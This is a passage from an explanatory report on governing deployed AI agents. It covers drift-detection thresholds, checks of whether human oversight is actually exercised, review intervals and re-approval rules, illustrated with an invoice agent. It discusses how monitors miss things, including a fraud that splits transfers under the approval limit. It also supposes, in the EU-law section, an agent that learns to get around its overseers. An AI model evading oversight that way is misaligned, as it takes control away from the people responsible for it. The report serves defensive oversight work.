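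Analysts in credit scoring, where the PSI is common, often treat a value below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change and anything higher as major change. Others put the upper boundary at 0.2, which would make the invoice agent's 0.24 a major change. These boundaries don't depend on the sample size. With 120 actions in each period, chance alone would push the index for these three actions above 0.1 in about one comparison in 20, but with 2,000 in each, chance would rarely push it above 0.006.

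The result also depends on how the company groups the actions. If it counted only "drafts" and "everything else", the shares would be 25% and 75% in both periods, and the index would be zero. The measures ignore how serious an action is. One change to a supplier's bank details among 2,000 actions matters more than 300 extra emails. An action that never occurred at approval makes both measures infinite, because the old share is zero. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but it is safer to report any new kind of action separately.

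RiskGate, the monitoring software that Marín and Chaudhary propose, calculates its thresholds instead of using the conventional boundaries. It measures the divergence in bits over the latest 300 transaction outcomes and, separately, the latest 200 tool calls. To set each threshold, it simulates 5,000 windows of the same size from the reference mix and picks the divergence that only a chosen share of them exceed. By default, the chance of a false alarm is 1% per check, split equally between the two measures. For the invoice agent's approved mix and windows of 200 actions, this gives a threshold of about 0.04 bits, and the September shift of 0.21 bits is about five times that.

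The paper also gives an example of fraud that the measure misses. A fraudster makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each below the $5,000 level that requires a second approval. The divergence is only about 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085. A separate rule catches the fraud by flagging several transfers to one destination that are each below the approval level but together exceed it. Marín and Chaudhary haven't tested RiskGate on live agents, so its detection rate in practice is unknown.

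### Telling drift from ordinary variation

Even an unchanged model's output varies, partly because servers process requests in batches whose contents differ. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* limited false alarms by flagging a change only when its measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.

An agent's workload also varies, as when invoices pile up at month-end. A reviewer should therefore compare similar periods, or first compare the two halves of the approval period to see how much the mix of actions varies when the agent hasn't changed. Related actions also often cluster. One difficult invoice may cause six lookups, so 2,000 actions carry less information than 2,000 independent ones. Marín and Chaudhary describe a correction for this in a related test. If the correlation between one observation and the next is 0.5, the effective sample size is a third of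 the number of observations.

Checking more measures raises the number of false alarms. With five independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. Setting each check's rate to 5% divided by the number of checks keeps the overall chance near 5%, but makes each check less sensitive.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, show how badly a poorly set threshold can perform. Their monitor tracks an agent's written reasoning, because an agent could keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. It converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers and measures how far the average of the latest 100 runs has moved from the average of validated runs. For the highest-risk agents, the validated average uses 500 runs. A common way to set the threshold is to split those 500 in half and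 measure how much the halves differ. But an average of 100 runs is noisier than an average of 250, so the threshold is too low. In simulation, it flagged about 90% of normal high-risk agents, when the target was 5%. Setting the threshold by resampling the validated runs in groups of 500 and 100 solved the problem.

With the corrected threshold, the monitor separated the ten normal agents in the simulation from the seven drifted ones. The normal agents scored between about 0.6 and 0.9 times their thresholds, and the drifted ones between 3.3 and 8.3 times. This is weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because the "reasoning" was synthetic data with no language model involved, and the researchers injected large drift. The result doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a small or gradual change, which is the harder problem. Rath's simulation of drifting agents has a similar weakness. Narayanan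 and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer.

Their two-stage response is useful with any measure. If the score is between the threshold and 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews a sample of the agent's reasoning while the agent keeps running. Most false alarms lead only to this review. The agent goes offline if the score is higher or if nobody resolves a flag in time.

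The invoice agent's rise in emails is far too large to be chance. Daily counts show that it began on 9 September, when the provider pointed the model name at a newer snapshot. The reviewer runs 50 saved invoices through both snapshots in the test system. When a total doesn't match, the older snapshot usually looks for a second purchase order first, while the newer one more often emails the supplier straight away. Every email concerns a real mismatch and the agent sends fewer than 50 a day, so it has broken no rule. But its behaviour has changed, and suppliers now receive questions that another lookup would have answered.

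### Declared and exercised oversight

A specification states when a person must be involved, and the logs record whether one was. *KYA* compares the two and gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is declared "hybrid", meaning a person is involved in some decisions, but runs autonomously 90% of the time.

The invoice agent's specification lets the payment system release payments of $1,000 or less automatically, and these make up about 1,800 of the quarter's 2,000 payments. Even if the agent followed the specification perfectly, about 90% of payments would go through without a person, so a figure of 90% isn't necessarily a problem. The reviewer should count only the cases in which the specification requires a person.

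For the invoice agent, there were 200 such payments. The reviewer looks up each one in the payment system and checks that a named clerk approved it before release. Only 20 pass. The other 180 went out without approval because a supervisor switched on an emergency release when the clerk went on leave on 10 July, and nobody switched it off. The $1,000 threshold was still in the settings, so comparing them with the baseline did not reveal the problem. The agent did what it should, since it only drafted the payments.

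Much of this would have been hard to see in the overall figures. The share of all payments released without a person rose from the expected 90% to 99%, but among payments that needed a clerk, it rose from zero to 90%.

The 20 approvals are also worth examining, because a log entry shows only that somebody pressed a button. Two-second approvals, or a record with no refusals, suggest that the clerk isn't really checking the drafts. Neither is conclusive, since a well-matched invoice may need little thought. The reviewer can ask the clerk to explain a few recent decisions.

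### New uses of the agent's output

None of these methods would find people who rely on the agent's output for something new but never send it a request. The reviewer can start by checking the access logs of the systems that hold the output for readers outside the team that owns the agent. In interviews, the reviewer can ask each person what they would have to do differently if the agent stopped for a week.

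The logs show that purchasing staff at the invoice agent's company download the agent's list of mismatched invoices every month. In interviews, they say they rank suppliers by number of mismatches to choose between them. The specification excludes vetting suppliers. The list is also a poor guide to a supplier's reliability, because a mismatch can result from a purchasing clerk typing the wrong price into the order.

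The change of model makes the ranking worse. Since 9 September the agent has recorded more mismatches because it looks for fewer alternative orders. A supplier with several open orders could drop in the ranking and lose business without doing anything differently.

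## Choosing how often to reconcile

The invoice agent's larger payments went out under an emergency release for 83 days before the October review found the problem. A monthly review would have found it by the start of August, and a daily count of unapproved payments would have found it almost at once. But full reviews take people's time and often find little, so an organisation has to weigh that time against the harm that changes do before anyone notices them.

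### Where the quarterly interval comes from

The quarterly interval probably comes more from accounting than from any study of how fast systems change. Listed companies in the United States have published quarterly results for decades, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required their chief executives and chief financial officers to certify the controls behind those results. Other checks are also quarterly. TechTarget's *Building governance for machine speed* lists quarterly access audits as a traditional governance practice.

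The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for organisations that handle card payments, also uses three months for several checks. One of them, reproduced in WithPCI's *12.4.2 Additional requirement for service providers only*, requires service providers to confirm at least every three months that staff are following security procedures, including those for configuration reviews and change management. The reviewers can't be the people who do the work. The rule seems to be based on the assumption that compliance slips between assessments, but it doesn't include any measurement of how fast.

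The PCI DSS checks that most resemble a reconciliation are less frequent. LBMC's *PCI 4.0 Recurring Task Checklist* (2025) lists reviews of user accounts and network security settings every six months. Security standards for AI often allow even longer intervals. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* calls for independent audits at least once every 12 months, with further assessments after significant changes. HITRUST, which publishes a security framework, calls for security assessments before a new model goes live, before a major infrastructure change, and at least annually after that.

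An organisation should define its reconciliation interval in days. If it only requires one review per quarter, reviews on 1 January and 30 June meet the requirement despite being 180 days apart. PCI DSS prevents this by defining "every three months" as every 90 to 92 days, or the same day of each third month, according to usd's *What Does "Periodically" Actually Mean?* The PCI Security Standards Council says that an organisation can't make up a missed check afterwards or backdate a later one.

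### What guidance for agents recommends

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* gives quarterly as an example of how often to review whether an agent still fits the company's processes, policies and legal duties. *Maintenance and drift* sets the minimum frequency at quarterly for every agent and monthly for high-stakes ones. Neither gives a reason for choosing three months.

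Government guidance is less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to reconcile their register of trusted agents "periodically" with the agents actually running, and IMDA recommends audits "at regular intervals", but neither recommendation specifies how often.

AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closest to a quarterly requirement. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a certificate lasts twelve months, but outside testers must check the agent at least every three months for harmful, out-of-scope or invented outputs and for unauthorised tool calls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which discloses a conflict of interest, compares four AI standards and finds that only AIUC-1 sets performance benchmarks that agents must meet.

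These tests cover behaviour, so an agent could pass them without anybody comparing its settings with the specification its owner approved. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the standard. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible.

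None of these standards requires quarterly reconciliation, so an organisation needs its own reasons for the interval it picks.

### How long a change stays undetected

Suppose unapproved changes reach an agent at random, at a constant average rate, and reviewers check the agent every *T* years. Suppose also that each review finds and fixes every such change. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two reviews, so it stays undetected for *T*/2 years on average. With quarterly reviews, that is about six and a half weeks.

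The same assumptions give the share of time that the agent spends out of specification. The chance that no change has arrived by time *t* after a review is e⁻ʳᵗ, so the chance that the agent has drifted by then is 1 − e⁻ʳᵗ. Averaging this over the whole interval gives:

1 − (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/(*rT*)

| Reviews | Average time undetected | Out of specification at 2 changes a year | Out of specification at 12 changes a year |
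|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 57% | 92% |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 21% | 68% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 8% | 37% |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2% | 11% |
| Daily | 12 hours | 0.3% | 1.6% |

Safety engineers use the same result for equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone tests it, such as an emergency valve that may have stuck open. They call it the average probability of failure on demand, and usually approximate it as half the failure rate times the time between tests. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades rarely used safety functions by this probability. The approximation works well when *rT* is small. For two changes a year and quarterly reviews, it gives 25%, compared with the exact 21%.

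An organisation can estimate *r* from its own reviews. The October comparison found three unexplained differences in the invoice agent's configuration after three months, which suggests about 12 a year. Three events are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 35 a year. Even so, a rate of two a year looks optimistic for this agent.

### The cheapest interval

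If each review costs *c*, reviews cost *c*/*T* a year. If one undetected change does *d* of damage per year, and *r* changes a year each last *T*/2, the damage comes to *rdT*/2 a year. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which happens at:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*))

Suppose a review costs $1,500 and an agent drifts twice a year. If an undetected change costs $24,000 a year, the cheapest interval between reviews is √(3,000/48,000) = 0.25 years, or one quarter. If it costs $216,000 a year, the cheapest interval is one month. Nine times the damage shortens the interval only to a third because the formula takes a square root.

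The square root also makes errors in the estimates less costly. In the $24,000 case, quarterly reviews and the remaining damage together cost $12,000 a year. Reviewing half as often raises the total to $15,000, or 25% more. But using the invoice agent's observed rate of 12 changes a year instead of two shortens the interval from three months to about five weeks.

### Where the formulas fail

Reviews miss some changes. If each review catches a given change 80% of the time, the average time undetected rises from half an interval to three-quarters of one, or nearly ten weeks with quarterly reviews. Slow repairs make the drift last longer still. If the access team takes three weeks after the review to remove a permission, the agent keeps it for those three weeks.

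Changes also cluster. Engineers grant emergency access at month-end, and suppliers release several updates together. A review just after a busy period will find more changes than a review just before it, even if the interval between reviews is the same.

A more serious problem is that the cost formula treats damage as a steady flow that stops when somebody finds the change. That suits the invoice agent's unnecessary emails to suppliers, but not its unapproved "update supplier" tool. Suppose a forged request to change a supplier's bank details arrives about once a month, and the first to arrive while the tool is in place succeeds. The exposure formula, with the rate of forged requests in place of *r*, gives the chance that one arrives before a review removes the tool. That chance is 68% with quarterly reviews, 37% with monthly reviews and 1.6% with daily reviews (right-hand column of the table).

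The money may be gone by the time a review finds the tool, and removing the tool won't bring it back. An average yearly cost is also the wrong measure if one such payment could ruin the company. Irreversible harm calls for a control that blocks the action, such as an account that can't edit bank details. Frequent reviews can then confirm that the block is still in place.

### The case that quarterly review is too slow

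Some of the strongest criticism of quarterly review comes from companies that sell an alternative. Airia, an AI governance vendor, argues that self-optimising agents change between reviews and that an audit log can't undo an irreversible action. It recommends continuous monitoring and rules that block forbidden actions. TechTarget's article goes further and calls periodic review of agents "essentially no review at all", because an agent might make millions of decisions before the next audit.

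A column in Gulf News argues that a passed test can reassure managers about a version of the agent that may no longer exist, whereas a failed test gets attention. It cites research commissioned by its author's organisation, in which only 34% of more than 800 compliance and IT leaders said their organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models. The sponsor appears to be Optro, a compliance-software vendor, because Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps* reports the same 34% and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI's Biggest Enterprise Risk May No Longer Be the Models* attributes research on the same subject to Optro.

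The exposure table supports much of the argument, even though there is a commercial interest behind it. Some failures also happen too quickly for any review schedule. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes an internal Meta agent that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

But Airia's argument depends heavily on agents that change themselves, and Airia gives no figures for how often that happens. The invoice agent has no memory and doesn't optimise itself. People and a model provider caused all its known changes.

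Srikumar and Nguyen argue that mature tools for monitoring agents in real time don't yet exist at the scale companies need. Logging every model call and reasoning step can be too expensive, and classifiers that check outputs as they appear can add over 20% to the cost of running a model. People then have to review the alerts, many of which are false. Comparing an agent's settings with a stored baseline is far cheaper than watching everything it does, so an organisation can do it continuously even if it can't afford full monitoring.

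### What people add to automated checks

AWS considers both automated analysis and human review necessary. Software can scan every agent's permissions daily, and people can judge whether a recent change was expected and whether the agent's access still suits its role. AWS warns that manual reviews happen too rarely to be enough by themselves, and that nobody acts on the findings when the process is fully automated. AWS sells the scanning tools, but its way of dividing the work fits what happened to the invoice agent.

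A daily comparison would have found the fifth tool within a day of 18 September instead of 13 days later. The emergency release let through about two unapproved payments a day, so a daily query would have caught it after one or two payments instead of 180. No comparison of settings would have shown that purchasing staff were using the mismatch list to rank suppliers. Discovering this took access logs and interviews, and someone then had to judge whether the ranking counted as vetting.

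The cost formula supports the same conclusion. If an automated comparison costs $1, the cheapest interval in the $24,000 example falls from three months to about two and a half days. Human review remains expensive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) reports that formal internal audits often take several weeks, and recommends continuous auditing to complement periodic audits.

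A practical design has three parts. Software compares the deployed settings with the baseline at least daily and alerts the owner to any difference. Certain events trigger a targeted check between scheduled ones. People do a full reconciliation at intervals based on the agent's risk. AWS adds a weekly review of the automated findings, so that alerts become change tickets instead of piling up.

The automated part needs checking too. If a language model does the comparison, it is exposed to the same drift, interface changes and tool failures as the agents it checks, as *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) acknowledges. Plain code is safer for comparing settings.

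### Events that should prompt a check

An owner should arrange a check when:

- the provider announces a new model or a retirement date, or a test suggests that the model has changed
- a supplier changes a tool or publishes a breaking change to its platform
- somebody changes the prompt, tools, data connections, permissions, memory or oversight settings
- a team moves the agent to another environment
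- the agent causes harm or nearly does, or a safeguard fails
- a temporary exception or emergency override passes its end date
- a company policy, business process or relevant law changes
- the owner leaves, or another team starts relying on the agent's output

IT leaders in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) advise retesting an agent after its model changes. *Maintenance and drift* recommends checking every dependent agent before an announced platform change takes effect. To catch changes in business rules, AWS suggests keeping a map of which agents depend on which processes and notifying the owners of affected agents when a process changes.

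Repeating the full review after every event would be wasteful. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to decide which evidence needs rechecking. Each piece of evidence, such as a test result, lists the components it depends on and whether each is critical, relevant or peripheral. For a critical component, a patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, a minor change requires rerunning the test, and a major change invalidates the evidence. The response is one step milder for a relevant component and two steps milder for a peripheral one.

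Under this scheme, a major model change would invalidate the invoice agent's acceptance-test results, which depend critically on the model, but not the export showing that the agent's account can't release payments. The scheme works only if people declare the dependencies correctly. It also doesn't account for many small changes adding up, so Srivastava advises organisations to set a cumulative limit.

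*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, finds no consensus on what should trigger re-certification. It recommends flagging or downgrading a certification after a material change until it is reviewed, but also warns auditors against overreacting.

Triggers fail when nobody notices the event. The provider pointed the invoice agent's model name at a newer snapshot without anyone at the company realising. People can also start relying on an agent gradually, with no single event to report. A scheduled review catches some of what the triggers miss.

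### Setting the frequency by risk

AWS warns against giving every agent the same schedule, because an agent that can change live data needs more scrutiny than one that only answers questions. Srivastava suggests four tiers, and describes the intervals as illustrative defaults that nobody has tested:

| Tier | Check of monitoring signals | Human review | Retest of controls | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
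| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Every six months | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

The tier depends on how serious the harm could be, how many people or transactions it could reach, how well tested the safeguards are, whether the evidence is current, and whether a problem would be detected before it caused harm. Srivastava rates a harm as equally serious with or without a safeguard. A safeguard can justify less frequent checks only once someone has shown that it works. If staff can't keep up with the schedule, the organisation gives its governance committee a list of the skipped checks instead of moving agents to a lower tier.

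The expiry dates also guard against forgotten reviews. If nobody renews an approval, it lapses, and the agent no longer has permission to run.

How often to reconcile also depends on how often people already see the agent's work. IMDA describes Dayos, a company whose agent handles internal IT requests. The agent resolves password resets and other easily reversed requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For riskier requests, an engineer approves each fix before the agent acts, and the agent isn't allowed to handle the riskiest. The low-risk work gets frequent audits partly because no engineer sees it as it happens.

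The invoice agent belongs in the top tier after October. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, and the review showed that the main safeguard, the clerk's approval, was out of use for most of the quarter. The company could compare settings and count unapproved payments every day, and do a full reconciliation every month. Once the clerk's approval is back and tests show that it works, the agent could move to the second tier, with a full reconciliation every quarter. Under Srivastava's rules, it could not move below the second tier while it can cause irreversible losses.

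## Deciding whether to restore the agent, update the record or seek new approval

The October review of the invoice agent produced seven findings: a newer model snapshot, a reworded prompt, a fifth tool, access to payroll files, a rise in emails to suppliers, 180 large payments that no clerk had approved, and purchasing staff who rank suppliers by the agent's list of mismatched invoices. For each finding, the company has to decide whether to restore the agent, update the record or seek new approval.

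### The decision sequence

Five questions settle most cases if the reviewer takes them in this order:

1. Could the agent cause serious or irreversible harm before anyone reaches a decision? If so, suspend the agent or the dangerous part of it, then go on to the other questions.
2. Did somebody with the authority to do so approve this change, for this agent, before it took effect?
3. Does the change fall inside the change envelope, the set of changes that the approver described and accepted in advance? If it does, and it met the envelope's conditions, update the record and stop here.
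4. Does the change alter the agent's purpose, the sensitivity of its data, its power to act, its human oversight or the people it affects?
5. Do the tests behind the original approval still apply to the running agent, and does it still pass them?

If the answer to question 4 is no and the answer to question 5 is yes, updating the record is enough. Otherwise the change is probably material, meaning that it undermines the approver's reasons for accepting the agent. The default is then to restore the agent. An owner who wants to keep the change can ask for re-approval, but the agent normally runs at its baseline until the approver decides.

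Suspending first disrupts little work if the company can switch off just one part of the agent. The invoice agent can still draft payments with its fifth tool disabled, whereas stopping the whole agent would delay about 30 drafts each working day. *Drift-detection integration*, a guide to connecting agent approvals with monitoring tools in financial firms, also puts action before review for agents on the strictest of its three approval paths. If such an agent gains a privileged role outside its approved baseline, and the firm's policy allows automatic rollback, the software removes the role and then notifies the reviewers.

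While a decision is pending, the agent should be kept in whichever state lets it do less harm, which isn't always the approved one. If an engineer cut the clerk's threshold to $500 without approval, for example, restoring the old threshold would weaken oversight while the finance director decides.

### Why authority and materiality need separate questions

Suppose an engineer corrects a misspelt word in the live prompt without a ticket. The agent is as safe as it was before, so the owner can accept the correction and update the record instead of restoring the misspelling. The company still needs to prevent unreviewed edits to live prompts, because the next one might delete the word "never".

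Now suppose the accounts payable manager files a ticket to let the agent release the payments it drafts, and the IT department approves it. This change needs re-approval, even though everyone followed the process and the deployed setting matches the ticket. The finance director approved an agent that could only draft payments. The manager and the IT department had authority to change a setting, but not to let an agent move the company's money. A reviewer who only matches differences to tickets would miss this and update the specification.

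A company that sent every unauthorised change for re-approval would waste the finance director's time on trivial edits, such as spelling changes. Updating the record for every authorised change would also be a problem, because enough changes with valid tickets could add up to an agent that no approver had ever considered.

Some changes, like the fifth tool, are both unauthorised and material. The approver may face pressure to accept such a change because it has caused no trouble so far. A fairer test is whether the approver would have accepted it on the day of the original approval, with the same evidence. The agent never called the fifth tool, so 13 days without trouble are no evidence of what would happen if it did.

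### Sorting changes by technical scope and business impact

AWS recommends classifying each change by technical scope and business impact. Technical scope is whether the change is to a prompt, a tool, the model or the architecture. Business impact ranges from none, through a minor adjustment or a significant process change, to an effect on compliance. Together, the two classifications determine who must approve the change and how much testing and documentation it needs.

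AWS leaves each organisation to fill in its own matrix. For the invoice agent, part of it might look like this:

| Proposed change | Technical scope | Business impact | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier wording in emails to suppliers | Prompt update | None | The owner approves after a short test |
| A newer snapshot of the same model | Model change | Minor adjustment | The owner approves if the snapshot meets conditions set in advance |
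| A lookup for a newly acquired subsidiary's purchase orders | Tool change | Significant process change | The finance director approves after new acceptance tests |
| Deleting the instruction to hold mismatched invoices | Prompt update | Compliance-affecting | The finance director approves after a full review |

The first and last rows have the same technical scope but very different consequences. A process that considered only technical scope would probably have sent both through the same quick route, which is the mistake AWS wants to prevent.

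A weakness here is that the person who judges the business impact is often the one who wants the change. *Drift-detection integration* reduces that discretion by tying the decision to the original application. It classes a change as major if it alters the answer to a question that determined the agent's risk classification. An agent on the strictest path then goes back to all five of its reviewers (security, privacy, compliance, legal and model risk), and their earlier sign-offs count only as history. A change to a descriptive field is minor, and for the same agent only the business sponsor and the security and privacy reviewers need to confirm it. A supposedly descriptive edit still counts as major if it widens the audience, the permitted connectors or the places where data may be stored.

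### Whether the agent still does the job that somebody approved

Both schemes work best when somebody proposes a change or software detects one. Nobody at the invoice agent's company proposed that purchasing staff use the agent's mismatch list to rank suppliers.

*Board Oversight of AI* (Erpenbach, Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2026) describes how a system can keep its approval, paperwork and place on the risk register while its practical role changes. A tool meant to support decisions can end up making them, because staff defer to it and the human reviewer signs off as a formality. Staff may also start ranking or screening documents with a model meant to summarise them, which carries different legal risks.

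She proposes a "functional continuity review" alongside the usual controls. Reviewers would periodically check that the system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as the system the board approved. They would also ask who now relies on it, and record each time whether its role is still the approved one. Model updates, changes of provider and new links to other systems could reopen approval.

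Erpenbach gives reasoning and typical cases but no data on how often roles shift this way. The proposal also doesn't specify which events should reopen approval, so on its own it could send a company back to its board whenever a new team read the agent's output. Question 4 helps avoid this. If the accounts team opens the mismatch list an hour earlier each day, the answer to question 4 stays the same. The answer changes if purchasing staff use the list to choose suppliers, because it then serves a new purpose and affects businesses that could lose orders as a result.

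### Approving changes in advance

A change envelope lets an owner make expected changes quickly while keeping control of unexpected ones. Medical device regulation has one of the most developed versions. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices describes three parts of the plan: the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make those modifications without a new submission.

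The same three parts would work for the invoice agent. The modification most likely to recur is a new model snapshot, since providers keep retiring old ones. An envelope for it might read:

> The accounts payable manager may move the agent to a newer snapshot of the same model if the snapshot passes every acceptance test and its mix of actions on 500 saved invoices has a population stability index below 0.1 against the approved snapshot. No other setting may change at the same time. The manager must pin the new snapshot by its full identifier and update the specification within two working days.

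September's snapshot change would have failed, because nobody tested the snapshot first or pinned it, and the index on live work reached 0.24. The agent still passes every acceptance test, so the change would have passed on those tests alone. The envelope therefore also needs a limit on the mix of actions, though the finance director could reasonably choose a figure other than 0.1.

*Drift-detection integration* and AWS both set the level of review once a change exists. With an envelope, the approver must decide this earlier, and it works only for changes that can be described in advance. An entry such as "any tool that improves efficiency" would extend approval to agents the finance director has never imagined. Changes to anything in question 4 should stay outside the envelope unless the approver has examined the exact change, such as adding one named database.

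*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies the idea to a self-improving agent used in credit decisions. If such an agent could rewrite itself freely, it would soon differ from the design that was assessed. The proposed agent may change only its harness, the software around the model. It must choose from a fixed set of edits, and each edit must pass a measured test before the agent adopts it.

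### Where existing rules draw the line

The EU AI Act has the best-known legal test for when a changed system needs new approval. It applies to high-risk systems, which must be checked against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law then treats the modified system as a new one that needs a new assessment.

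Under Article 43(4) of the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn after launch, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), a change of intended purpose requires a new assessment, and a new data source or relabelled training data may require one, depending on whether it affects compliance.

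*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) presents a model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8% after fine-tuning. The paper treats even this drop only as evidence for a legal decision, because Article 3(23) of the Act sets no numeric threshold for "affects". A company that adopts this wording for its own agents will need to add thresholds or name the person who decides.

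Other regimes have different rules for which changes need new approval. The EU's rules for banks' internal credit-risk models date from 2014 (Delegated Regulation 529/2014). FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, introduced its current approach to categorising changes in 2025.

| Rule | Needs a new decision | Can go ahead with less |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | A change that the provider planned and described in the original assessment |
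| FDA, medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | A change that follows an authorised plan |
| EU banks' credit-risk models (2014 text) | Listed kinds of change, or a fall of at least 1.5% in the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures, or of at least 15% in those the model covers | Other changes, which the bank reports to its supervisor before or after making them |
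| FedRAMP (2025 categories) | A change likely to alter the service's impact level, which needs a new assessment | Routine changes need no notice, "adaptive" ones need notice afterwards, and "transformative" ones need notice in advance |

The bank rule can use percentages because a change to a credit-risk model affects one main number, the bank's risk-weighted exposures. These determine how much capital the bank must hold, so if they fall, it can hold less. An agent has no single number like this, and a company that invented one could miss a dangerous new permission that nobody has used yet.

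The bank thresholds apply only to falls, which relax the requirement on the bank, and this asymmetry is still worth copying. A company could demand more evidence for a change that loosens a control on the invoice agent than for one that tightens it.

Other EU product laws have similar tests. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance with cybersecurity requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* treats the AI Act's test as a translation of this older product-law concept.

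The invoice agent probably isn't a high-risk system. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify finance and accounting agents as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, which this one doesn't. The company can still use the Act's test, but the law doesn't require it to.

### Drift that comes from the agent itself

Article 3(23) is easiest to apply when someone makes a change on a known date. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases for agents whose behaviour shifts as they run.

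Anticipated adaptation, such as choosing tools from a documented list, learning from the conversation within a session or retrieving documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it in the original assessment. Continued learning, in which the agent updates its model from live data or user interactions, may be a substantial modification unless the assessment covered it. Emergent drift is the hardest case. An agent might find new ways to combine its tools, build up memory that gradually changes its behaviour, or learn to get around its overseers. The provider may not notice these changes, and then can't tell whether the agent is still the one it assessed.

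The EU's general test for software changes doesn't settle whether a drifted agent needs new approval. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, an updated product counts as new if the update changes its functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the update also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and somebody then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues point out that gradual drift has no obvious date of modification, and nobody supplies the product again.

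None of the three cases covers the invoice agent. Its extra emails came from a provider's new snapshot, not from anything the agent learned or discovered. Most drift that companies have publicly documented also began with a change someone made, and a reviewer can test that change directly against Article 3(23).

Nannini and colleagues conclude from the third case that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. The timing is wrong, because the high-risk duties had not begun to apply when the paper appeared in April 2026, and the paper itself refers elsewhere to enforcement starting in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, then postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, as *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* notes, and to 2 August 2028 for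 AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Until those dates, the duties can't keep such an agent off the market, although data protection law and other rules already apply.

The argument is much stronger as a prediction about December 2027. The Act will require logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after launch. A provider that can't detect when its agent leaves the tested range will struggle to show that it meets any of these requirements. But the Act doesn't require providers to detect every deviation, and how much they must detect is open to interpretation. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. Nannini and colleagues also state that no suitable methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems have been published. Read strictly, their position would exclude every high-risk multi-agent system, but regulators may accept less.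 Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's results as empirical evidence that drift is measurable, but those results came from a simulation.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the legal claim. A provider should save versions of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, monitor the agent's behaviour against the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when drift passes a threshold. The provider should also write down how it decides whether a change is a substantial modification. A company with an ordinary office agent needs the same records to answer questions 4 and 5.

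### What US bank supervisors have published

In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which many banks had used as a template for governing AI. The new guidance covers how banks develop, use, validate, monitor and govern models, including those they buy from vendors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

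The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the guidance, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything left out. A bank therefore can't cite it as a rule for re-approving its agents, but one of its principles would still suit them. When a bank extends a model beyond its original use, sound practice involves analysing the new use and its limitations and reviewing the existing controls.

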